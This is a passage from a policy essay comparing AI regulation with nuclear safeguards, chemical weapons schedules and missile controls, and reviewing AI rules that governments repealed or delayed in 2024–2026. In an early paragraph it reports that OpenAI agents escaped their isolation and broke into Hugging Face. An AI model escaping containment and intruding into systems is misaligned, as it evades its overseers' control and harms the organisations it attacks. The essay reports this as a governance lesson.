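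Military use and surveillance were already familiar concerns in 2023. Legislators left them off these lists because other rules covered them or because governments wanted to exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act, for instance, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Maldonado groups surveillance with privacy and discrimination, as subjects for laws about how people use a system rather than how developers build it. Both subjects could naturally come up again in talks between two military powers.

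A risk can also be on a list without receiving enough attention. In April 2025, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for further research because they did not yet meet its conditions for full tracking. Fifteen months later, its agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. The company had listed the right kind of risk but given much of it too low a priority. A treaty that required a safety case for every listed risk would have prevented that mistake in setting priorities, but it would also have required more paperwork on risks that were still remote.

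### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for each tracked risk. A capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. A model with a High capability must have safeguards before it is deployed. One with a Critical capability must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

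In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, it said GPT-6 Astra might be Critical and kept many internal jobs involving the model paused until it could move them to more secure systems. In September, it confirmed the Critical rating and said the model could by then find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

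The category still applied as the severity rose. A rule that listed only "cyberattack" would have covered Astra, but it would not have required OpenAI to do more than it had done for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework did require more, because the company had decided in advance what it would have to do at each level. Negotiators could also set the requirements for each level in advance, which would avoid another round of talks every time a model reached a new level.

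Their scale could still run out of levels. OpenAI adopted its two levels in April 2025 and reached the top one in cybersecurity less than 17 months later. If hacking ability keeps improving, the framework has no higher level to trigger further precautions. A safety case can handle this better because it asks whether the safeguards are good enough for the particular model. Its weakness is that someone must make that judgment. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

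### Whether a broad category can bind a state

"Cyberattack" has stayed on every list partly because the word covers so much. It could mean a teenager's fraud, sabotage of a power grid or a government's own spying. A state that promised to prevent AI cyberattacks could claim to have kept its promise after almost any event. "Incident", the key term in the American and Chinese alert channel, is just as broad. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the AFP preview, asks whether it includes a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash.

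This uncertainty could be dangerous. The researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Broad wording can bind states, as the general purpose clause in chemical weapons law does, but officials need a way to apply it to particular cases.

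A rule can define the harm it aims to prevent. Maldonado says that American state laws on frontier AI describe catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Those criteria don't go out of date when models improve, but a regulator trying to prevent such a catastrophe still has to predict which models could cause it.

A treaty could be more precise about procedure. Each state could promise that its large developers will write a safety case covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control before a frontier training run and again before wide internal use. The developer would name the people who approved the case, state what would make it lapse, and tell its government if it lapsed. Another state could ask whether a current safety case existed without first agreeing on what counts as a cyberattack. States would find it much harder to agree on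 whether the case was any good.

The parties could let a technical body set the required contents and revise them as evidence changes. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could do some of this work, but ARI objects in principle to letting companies that might benefit from weak oversight write the rules that bind them. Governments would at least need the power to reject the body's standards.

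Governments would also have to decide how much of a safety case to show each other. A full safety case describes the weak points in a developer's defenses, and a rival state could use it to steal a model. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) would not require sharing full safety cases. Trump had said in September that he was "not looking to open it up". Governments might therefore exchange only a short summary that gives the date of the safety case, the risks it covers and the events that would make it lapse.

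## Nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons and missile controls

Agreements on nuclear material, chemical weapons and missiles are decades old and much older than any AI rule, so they are a better test of how long a rule's target can last. Nuclear inspectors have long had to check other countries' work without taking away their secrets. Since the early 1970s, governments have been able to ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to examine their most sensitive plant designs on site, so that no copy leaves the country.

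### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The standard text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It is meant to ensure that inspectors notice in time if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from peaceful use, and to deter states from trying through the risk of early discovery.

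1. The state declares its nuclear material in a first report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes each facility and how material moves through it.
2. The state keeps accounts. It divides its facilities into areas where it can measure everything that enters or leaves, reports each month's changes within 30 days, and takes physical inventories.
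3. Inspectors check the accounts. They compare the state's reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements, and use seals and surveillance to find out whether anyone has moved material between visits.

The agency then calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = starting inventory + increases − decreases − final inventory

For example, a plant that starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg should have 210 kg left. If it has only 207 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. That doesn't prove theft, because the plutonium may still be somewhere in the plant, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

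The IAEA uses a threshold called the significant quantity to judge how much missing nuclear material matters. This is the approximate amount for which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. Its inspectors also consider how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested the other parts.

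| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | the same |
| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the agency has used these uranium figures since its first safeguards glossary in 1980. Such figures depend partly on assumptions about who might build a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions and uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore explains that if the IAEA halved its plutonium figure to match, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. The significant quantity has therefore lasted partly because changing it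 would be expensive.

Accounting also has limits at big plants. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, concluded that the usual accounting methods could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at a plant that reprocessed much more than 100 tons of used fuel. A plant that processed 2,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be off by 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. Seals, cameras and checks of the plant's design make diversion harder, but nobody can say precisely how much harder.

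### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

Most uranium needs enrichment, which raises its share of uranium-235, before it can fuel a power reactor or a bomb. The early commercial plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Centrifuges, which spin the gas, later replaced diffusion everywhere. Nuclear Engineering International reports that France closed its diffusion plant after 33 years and that its centrifuge replacement uses a fiftieth of the electricity. The world's last diffusion plant was at Paducah, Kentucky, according to World Nuclear News' *Paducah enrichment plant to be closed*. It dated from the early 1950s and stopped enriching uranium in 2013.

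The standard safeguards agreement did not need rewriting for the new machines. It applies to any "isotope separation plant", whatever its method, and requires the state to account for the uranium that passes through. A kilogram of enriched uranium is equally dangerous whether it comes from a centrifuge or a diffusion plant. The drafters also left the practical details of inspection to separate arrangements, which the IAEA and each state can change without amending the agreement.

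The real test of the compulsory agreement came at centrifuge plants in countries such as the Netherlands, where the plants' owners did not want inspectors to see how the centrifuges worked. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disputes of this kind delayed a standard way of inspecting these plants for more than a decade. France and the United States are poor examples of how well the agreement coped, because states with nuclear weapons accept safeguards voluntarily and only at selected sites.

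Six holders of the technology began negotiating a solution with the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom in November 1980. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes how, two and a half years later, they settled on a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. Even close partners had found it hard to agree. Walker found that in 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make a separate deal for the plant in which all three had a stake.

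A new technology had raised the question of what inspectors could access, but most of the time spent settling it went to commercial secrecy and disagreements between governments. AI companies would probably also cite commercial secrecy in objecting to inspectors in their data centers. In both cases, states could agree on what to regulate years before they agreed on what an inspector may look at.

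New materials could have caused more difficulty than new machines. In 1999 the IAEA's governing board considered neptunium and americium, which the standard agreement does not treat like plutonium or uranium. It judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than the risk from those two materials and saw practically no risk from americium at the time. The board asked states to provide information voluntarily, and the agency wrote to 39 of them. The list of dangerous materials was therefore not completely closed, but two minor candidates after almost three decades were a manageable addition.

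### Iraq's undeclared program

Iraq ran a large secret nuclear weapons program while IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities every year under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), of the Congressional Research Service, write that the program went "virtually undetected" until inspectors with a United Nations mandate uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The IAEA needed more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites over six years to uncover and dismantle the program.

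The standard agreement was meant to cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, including any it failed to declare. But on routine visits inspectors could go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance and see only the records for those places. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it normally needed the state's consent. In practice, inspectors checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct and had little chance to find out whether they were complete.

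Safeguards failed in Iraq because the agreement did not give inspectors enough access to find what Iraq was hiding. The agreement had not gone out of date. The nuclear material that safeguards track had not changed, bomb-makers still needed it, and no government had repealed the agreement. A rule can therefore fail for lack of access even when its target is stable, however slowly the technology changes.

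In 1993 the IAEA began a review of the whole safeguards system. It made some improvements under its existing powers, but others required new legal authority. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state with a protocol in force must also report on its uranium mines, which the 1972 agreement exempts, and on some nuclear waste that is no longer under safeguards. It must also let inspectors visit more places. With this extra information, the agency can sometimes conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999.

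The protocol is voluntary, and states adopted it slowly. The IAEA board had approved 46 protocols by December 1999. In October 2017, twenty years after the model text, Kerr and Nikitin counted 129 in force. By comparison, the agency applied safeguards of some kind in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Even with more access, inspectors need to know where to look. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that finding undeclared facilities probably mattered more than measuring material better at declared ones. It also pointed out that the IAEA is not an intelligence agency and relies on its members for information. Since 1985, those members had refused to let its budget grow in real terms. The office saw the basic limit as how much sovereignty states were willing to give up.

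### A ban on chemical weapons and a list of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans toxic chemicals according to their intended use. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and amount fit that use. The ban therefore covers a new poison as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon. The convention also has lists of particular chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and let inspectors check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules.

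In 2018 someone used Novichok, a kind of nerve agent, to try to murder the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that the Soviet Union had developed Novichok agents before the convention existed, but no schedule covered them. The ban still applied to the attack because it did not depend on the schedules. The omission did affect verification, because the strict duties to declare Schedule 1 chemicals and submit to checks did not apply to Novichok.

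The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2018, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), published by the OPCW, which carries out the convention. Russia made a separate proposal, and the members adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, as Costanzi Research notes, almost 20 months after the first proposal. Chemistry World reports that they added five families of chemicals and were the first additions since 1997.

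The schedules omitted Novichok for 22 years even though it predated them, so fast-moving chemistry did not cause the gap. Members added it only after a notorious attack and the months of argument that followed.

Twenty months would be far too slow for a list of AI models, since at the pace of 2024 to 2026 about twelve new models would take the lead in that time. The convention compensates for slow lists with a broad ban that covers anything they leave out. An AI treaty could copy that structure by prohibiting certain uses of AI in general terms and keeping a separate list of systems that states must report.

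But purpose is harder to judge for AI. A nerve agent has few peaceful uses, so a state that owns tons of it will struggle to explain why. A model that can find flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them, and inspectors can't tell from its size which use its owner intends. A ban based on purpose would also fail to cover accidents. No person had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so a rule against building AI for cyberattacks would not have applied.

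### Missiles, drones and a fixed number

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of vehicles that can deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It now has 35 members, and its guidelines are voluntary. The regime uses numerical thresholds to define its strictest category, which covers missiles and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to start from a "strong presumption to deny" any export of these, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

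Large drones then became common military equipment. Some can carry 500 kg for 300 km, so the guidelines treat them like missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead, although militaries mostly want them for surveillance and conventional strikes. The regime exempts aircraft with pilots, so a member could sell a fighter jet more easily than a slower drone. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a defense of American policy, calls the regime "gravely out of date" for many of these aircraft.

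The missile regime's definition explicitly includes reconnaissance drones, so the rule-makers had not overlooked them. The problem was that range and payload became a worse guide to which drones could threaten a city with a nuclear weapon. The EU's first draft of the AI Act had a different problem, which was that it lacked a category for general-purpose models.

From 2017 the United States proposed using speed as well. Other members did not agree on a change, even after American officials revised the proposal several times. In July 2020 the United States announced its own interpretation, which put some drones slower than 800 km an hour in the less strict category. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* gives the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as examples. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it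 reviews fighter jet exports. This made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones, Reuters (2025) reported.

Technology made the MTCR's numerical limits a poor fit for drones, but commercial interests determined when and how the United States stopped applying them. An American official said the new policy would keep the country from "ceding that space to Turkey and China", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. China is not an MTCR member, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

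The old limit still had some value. Experts have worried for at least 25 years that a buyer could convert drones into cruise missiles, though RAND, a research organization, played down that risk in studies from 2014 and 2018. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could make it easier to relax controls on missiles with conventional warheads.

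Still, members of the missile regime used the same two numbers for 30 years before the United States proposed treating some drones differently, and the numbers continue to apply to ballistic and cruise missiles. No compute threshold has lasted nearly as long. The regime's weakness was that its 35 member governments had no quick way to agree on an update, which left the strongest member free to reinterpret the rule alone.

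### If a bomb needed less plutonium every year

Physics sets a minimum for the amount of fissile material in a bomb, but nothing comparable fixes how much computing power a developer needs to train a model with a given dangerous ability. A skilled bomb designer may need less material than a beginner, which is one reason two official figures for plutonium differ by a factor of two, but designers can't keep reducing the amount every year. Supporters of international AI rules often compare computing power with plutonium or enriched uranium because both are scarce and countable, but the comparison fails on the most important number, the amount needed.

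Suppose the significant quantity of plutonium fell by a factor of g each year. After t years it would be

S(t) = 8 kg / g^t

With g = 3, close to the 2.8 that researchers estimated for language models, the present safeguards would soon stop making sense:

| Years from now | Significant quantity | Effect under present rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 kg | inspectors look for a loss of 8 kg |
| 1 | 2.7 kg | a site with 5 kg, which gets at most one routine inspection a year, could hold almost two bombs' worth |
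| 2 | 890 g | a state could make a bomb from the 1 kg it may exempt from safeguards |
| 3 | 300 g | a 20 kg measurement error at a large plant could hide 67 bombs' worth |
| 4 | 99 g | inspections would have to be 81 times as frequent, if Moore's rule of proportion still held |
| 5 | 33 g | the exempt kilogram would be enough for 30 bombs |

The researchers' 95% interval for g runs from 1.8 to 5.3. After five years, the significant quantity would be about 420 grams at the low end and 2 grams at the high end. Even at the slower rate, a state's exempt kilogram would then be enough for two bombs.

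The IAEA could not solve this by lowering the figure every year, because it would have to inspect laboratories, hospitals and factories that it now ignores, and the amounts would eventually be too small for its instruments to measure. A compute limit meant to keep a fixed AI ability out of reach would likewise have to fall from 10^25 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in five years.

Plutonium also differs from AI in that a state needs more of it to make a second bomb, but can run a second copy of a model with the same weights and enough chips. The IAEA's accounts add up because material that leaves one place has to be somewhere else, whereas a company can copy a model's weights without anything going missing.

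### What inspectors could still count

The best reply is that inspectors can still count chips and measure electricity even if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Chips are easier to count than plutonium stuck in a plant's pipes, and inspectors could apply the IAEA's equation to them. If a data center started the year with 100,000 AI chips, received 20,000 and retired 5,000, it should have 115,000. If inspectors found 114,200, they would know that 800 were missing.

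Those 800 chips are less than 1% of the total but could still matter. If each could perform 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed, together they would perform about 10^25 operations in a year, the European threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, five years later all 800 could train an equally capable model in a day and a half, and three or four of them could do it in a year.

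Inspectors could not rely on electricity use to find as few as 800 chips. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, together they would use 1.2 MW. Data centers already become harder for outsiders to find below 100 MW.

Counting chips works much better for the largest training runs. At the same chip speed, training a model like Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 160,000 chips. No state could plausibly lose track of that many, and their power supply would be hard to hide. As long as the most capable new models need large clusters, governments can find out who is able to build them.

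A count of chips would therefore give governments time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appeared in a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train. With g = 3, the requirement would take a little over four years to fall to the 10^25 FLOP that 800 missing chips could perform in a year. With the researchers' range for g, it would take between three and eight years. Faster chips would shorten that time, as would the theft or publication of the model's weights. During those years, governments could repair vulnerable software or improve their defenses against biological weapons, but they could not assume that the ability would stay with a few large companies.

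A fixed number of chips could not serve as a threshold for AI inspections the way 8 kg of plutonium does for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA can mostly ignore a few grams of plutonium because nobody can make a bomb from them. An AI inspectorate could guarantee for a few years at most that nobody could build a dangerous system with a small cluster.

A chip register would also have the weakness that Iraq exploited, because inspectors can only check records against chips that someone has declared. Reports from chip factories would help, much as reports on uranium mines help the IAEA. But to find undeclared chips, inspectors would need the right to enter undeclared buildings, and many governments were slow to accept even the Additional Protocol's wider access.

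## AI rules that governments repealed, delayed or rewrote

Most governments that accepted nuclear safeguards have kept them for decades, but many AI rules have lasted only months. Between 2024 and 2026, American and European officials vetoed one prominent AI bill, abandoned two federal measures, and rewrote or delayed parts of two laws. These cases support the pacing objection only if officials acted because the technology had changed.

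The table gives the reasons officials stated, which may not be their only ones.

| Instrument | What happened | Stated reason | Part played by technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | A model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger | Supplied the argument |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | New president revoked it, January 2025 | It held back American innovation | None stated |
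| Summits that began at Bletchley (November 2023) | US and UK refused to sign the Paris declaration, February 2025 | US: fear of excessive regulation. UK: text too vague and weak on national security | None stated |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Commerce Department dropped it, May 2025 | Burden on companies, harm to diplomacy | None stated |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Legislature amended it, March 2026 | To match California's law | The change ignored a technical trend |
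| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | EU postponed them, July 2026 | Technical standards were not ready | Indirect at most |

### The order that lasted 15 months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to report their training plans and how they protected them, who held the finished weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its faults. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and power. The order also required the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models.

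Three figures determined who had to report:

- more than 10^26 operations for training a model;
- more than 10^23 operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences;
- a top speed of 10^20 operations a second for a cluster in a single data center with fast internal connections.

All three figures in the order were provisional. The Secretary of Commerce had to define the technical conditions and then update them "as needed on a regular basis". The drafters therefore expected the numbers to go out of date.

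President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the 59th of 78 items listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The opening paragraphs of that document criticize diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but do not mention AI. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 gave an AI-related reason, that some existing policies were barriers to American innovation. It made American dominance in AI the government's goal and directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. Trump did not claim in either of his orders that the thresholds were wrong or that models had outgrown them.

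### Whether any model had crossed the line

No publicly known model seems to have passed 10^26 operations before the revocation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so. Epoch's data leave out models that companies never announced, and the estimates are rough. The highest estimate for a model released before the revocation is 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It relies partly on a method of estimating compute from test scores, which was off by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch checked it. An underestimate of that size would put Gemini just over 10^26. Epoch could not estimate the compute for OpenAI's o1.

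AI developers had already passed the other two thresholds. EvolutionaryScale said it had trained ESM3, a protein model announced in June 2024, with about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold. By September 2024, xAI's Colossus had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together run at roughly 10^20 operations a second, the other threshold.

The 10^26 threshold probably applied to at least one developer too, because the order covered training that was under way or planned. Epoch estimates that Grok 3's training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. That would take 133 days on 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, and more than two months even on 200,000. xAI must therefore have been training the model before 20 January, when Trump revoked the reporting duty. Grok 3 was the first known model large enough to trigger that duty, and it was nearing release.

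The main counterargument is that compute was already a weaker guide to risk when the order was revoked. OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o1 four months earlier, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, on the day of the revocation. R1's base model is not among the 33 that Epoch lists as trained with at least 10^25 operations, so its training compute was probably at least ten times below the American threshold. Keeping the same threshold in 2025 would have missed some models worth examining.

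That problem affected only one trigger, though, and the Commerce Department had the power to change it. The order's targets were developers, model weights and computing clusters, all of which still mattered in January 2025. The number of covered models would not have overwhelmed officials either, since even Epoch's most aggressive scenario had only about 80 notable models above 10^26 by 2027. The revocation was a political decision, made before anyone could find out whether the department would have kept the figures up to date.

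### Technical arguments for political decisions

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This technical objection was reasonable in the month that o1 appeared. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. If the threshold had been his decisive objection, he would have had even more reason to reject SB 53, since reasoning models were common by then.

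The larger difference between the bills was in the duties they imposed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue over severe harm, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information. The technical criticism was sound, but it does not explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models and had a condition that the computing cost at least $100 million. Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording. The coverage of distilled models had been becoming more useful, since distillation was already one of the cheapest ways to get a capable model with little training compute. New York made the changes because companies would find two matching state laws easier to follow, which is a real benefit but has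 nothing to do with the pace of AI.

### A rule that officials never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule limited how many advanced American chips most countries could buy and restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models. The Biden administration issued it on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the department promised a replacement.

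The rule was then out of use but not properly repealed. According to a later GAO decision, the department said that it had only begun the repeal process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury explains that GAO still counted the instruction not to enforce the rule as a separate rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. In February 2026 the bureau submitted a final regulation to rescind parts of the old rule, but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

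Technology can't have made the Diffusion Rule obsolete in the four months before officials abandoned it. The case is more useful as a warning that records of this kind can mislead, since a count of the rules on the books would have included the Diffusion Rule long after companies had stopped preparing to follow it.

### Late standards and changing summits

The EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because standards bodies were late in producing the European technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance. According to the National Law Review, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. They moved the duties for some systems to December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and for others to August 2028, 12 months later than planned.

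The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023. If they took as long to develop as the international standard on AI risk management, they would be ready between May 2027 and May 2028, close to the new dates. The original timetable allowed less time than standard-setting usually takes.

The EU's delay of its rules for high-risk systems supports the pacing objection's claim that rule-making is slow, but not its claim that the technology changes quickly. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications or assesses people for loans, and governments will still care about those uses in 2028. The EU kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, although those models change much faster. One reason is that experts had already drafted a code of practice for them, in less than a year. The timing seems to have depended more on whether the supporting documents were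 ready than on how quickly the technology was changing.

Competition between states also contributed. European businesses and several governments had asked for lighter rules so that their companies would not fall behind American and Chinese ones. The pace of AI matters indirectly here, since a year of caution seems riskier when rivals' models are improving every month. Trump made a similar argument in his January 2025 order, which emphasized dominance, and repeated it that December in a second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Anthropic also cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause.

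The international AI summits show the same change in priorities. The first, at Bletchley in November 2023, was the AI Safety Summit. It was followed by the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The American government and the hosts' choice of subject had changed since Bletchley, but the dangers discussed there remained, since the models of 2025 were more capable than those of 2023.

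### How much six cases can show

None of the six changes happened because a rule's target had disappeared. Newsom used technology as an argument, and it may have added to the competitive pressure behind some of the other changes. But six cases are few, and they are not independent, since one change of president explains the end of the Biden order, the end of the Diffusion Rule and the American refusal in Paris. All the domestic rules are American or European, so they are poor evidence about how China, India or Brazil treats its own rules.

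A sample of rules that governments repealed or weakened also leaves out some failures caused by technology, because officials have little reason to repeal a rule that has stopped doing anything. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations went out of date while the law around it stayed in force, so it would never appear on a list of repeals. The repealed and weakened rules are therefore good evidence of why governments withdraw rules, but not of how often technology makes rules useless.

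### Governments that returned to the same subjects

Governments' later actions are better evidence about the targets. California enacted a law for frontier developers a year after the veto. The Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad in November 2026, 18 months after it dropped the Diffusion Rule. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than 17 months after he revoked Biden's order. Under the new order, the government again asks developers to let it examine frontier models before release.

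The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The two differ considerably in strength:

| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | compulsory | voluntary |
| Trigger | amount of computing | classified tests of hacking ability |
| What companies provide | plans, security measures and test results | up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model |
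| Dangers tested for | biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and self-replication | mainly hacking |

The new trigger has one advantage, because a test of hacking ability could catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But developers can't know in advance whether secret tests will cover a planned model, and another government could not copy the trigger or check how officials applied it. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

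The White House Accord of September 2026 was voluntary too. The president had removed compulsory reporting and was now endorsing safety commitments, but withdrawing them would be even easier than revoking an executive order, because there would be no legal duty to end.

Technical progress helped cause this return. The June order treats advanced AI as a new means of attack, and it followed a spring in which models became much better at hacking. Rapid progress can therefore make governments want rules as well as make existing rules obsolete, though the pacing objection usually covers only obsolescence.

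### The agreements between Trump and Xi

The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the earlier meetings, they agreed to improve communication about AI risks and to extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The agreement on AI risks led to plans for a safety channel, announced in September. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

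The most specific result was the agreement Bessent announced in November to keep humans involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Chinese accounts were more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. The article still uses "artificial intelligence" two months after the supposed agreement on a new name.

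A promise to keep humans involved should not go out of date as AI models improve, because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. But "involved" is vague. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is involved, and no foreign inspector could tell how carefully he read it. Bessent's version also lets each government decide which military actions are "major".

These agreements also depend heavily on the two presidents. Trump, who had two years left in office, told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries had just objected to new American limits on renting chips, and The Straits Times reports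 that the Chinese government was considering retaliation. A trade dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks even if nothing about AI changed.

### Whether a treaty would last longer

Treaties ought to survive elections better than executive orders do. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day, while leaving a treaty usually takes formal notice and damages relations with the other members. Even so, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States left a missile treaty with Russia in 2019.

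Only one comparable treaty on AI exists so far. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those aims are broad enough to stay relevant through many generations of models. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, ten of which had signed on the first day.

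But the convention is not yet in force, more than two years after it opened for signature. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The only one so far is the European Union's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

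Portfolio summarizes an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments express support for an idea. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and changes to national law. It would also help create the convention's monitoring body, which could gradually develop common expectations about what members must do.

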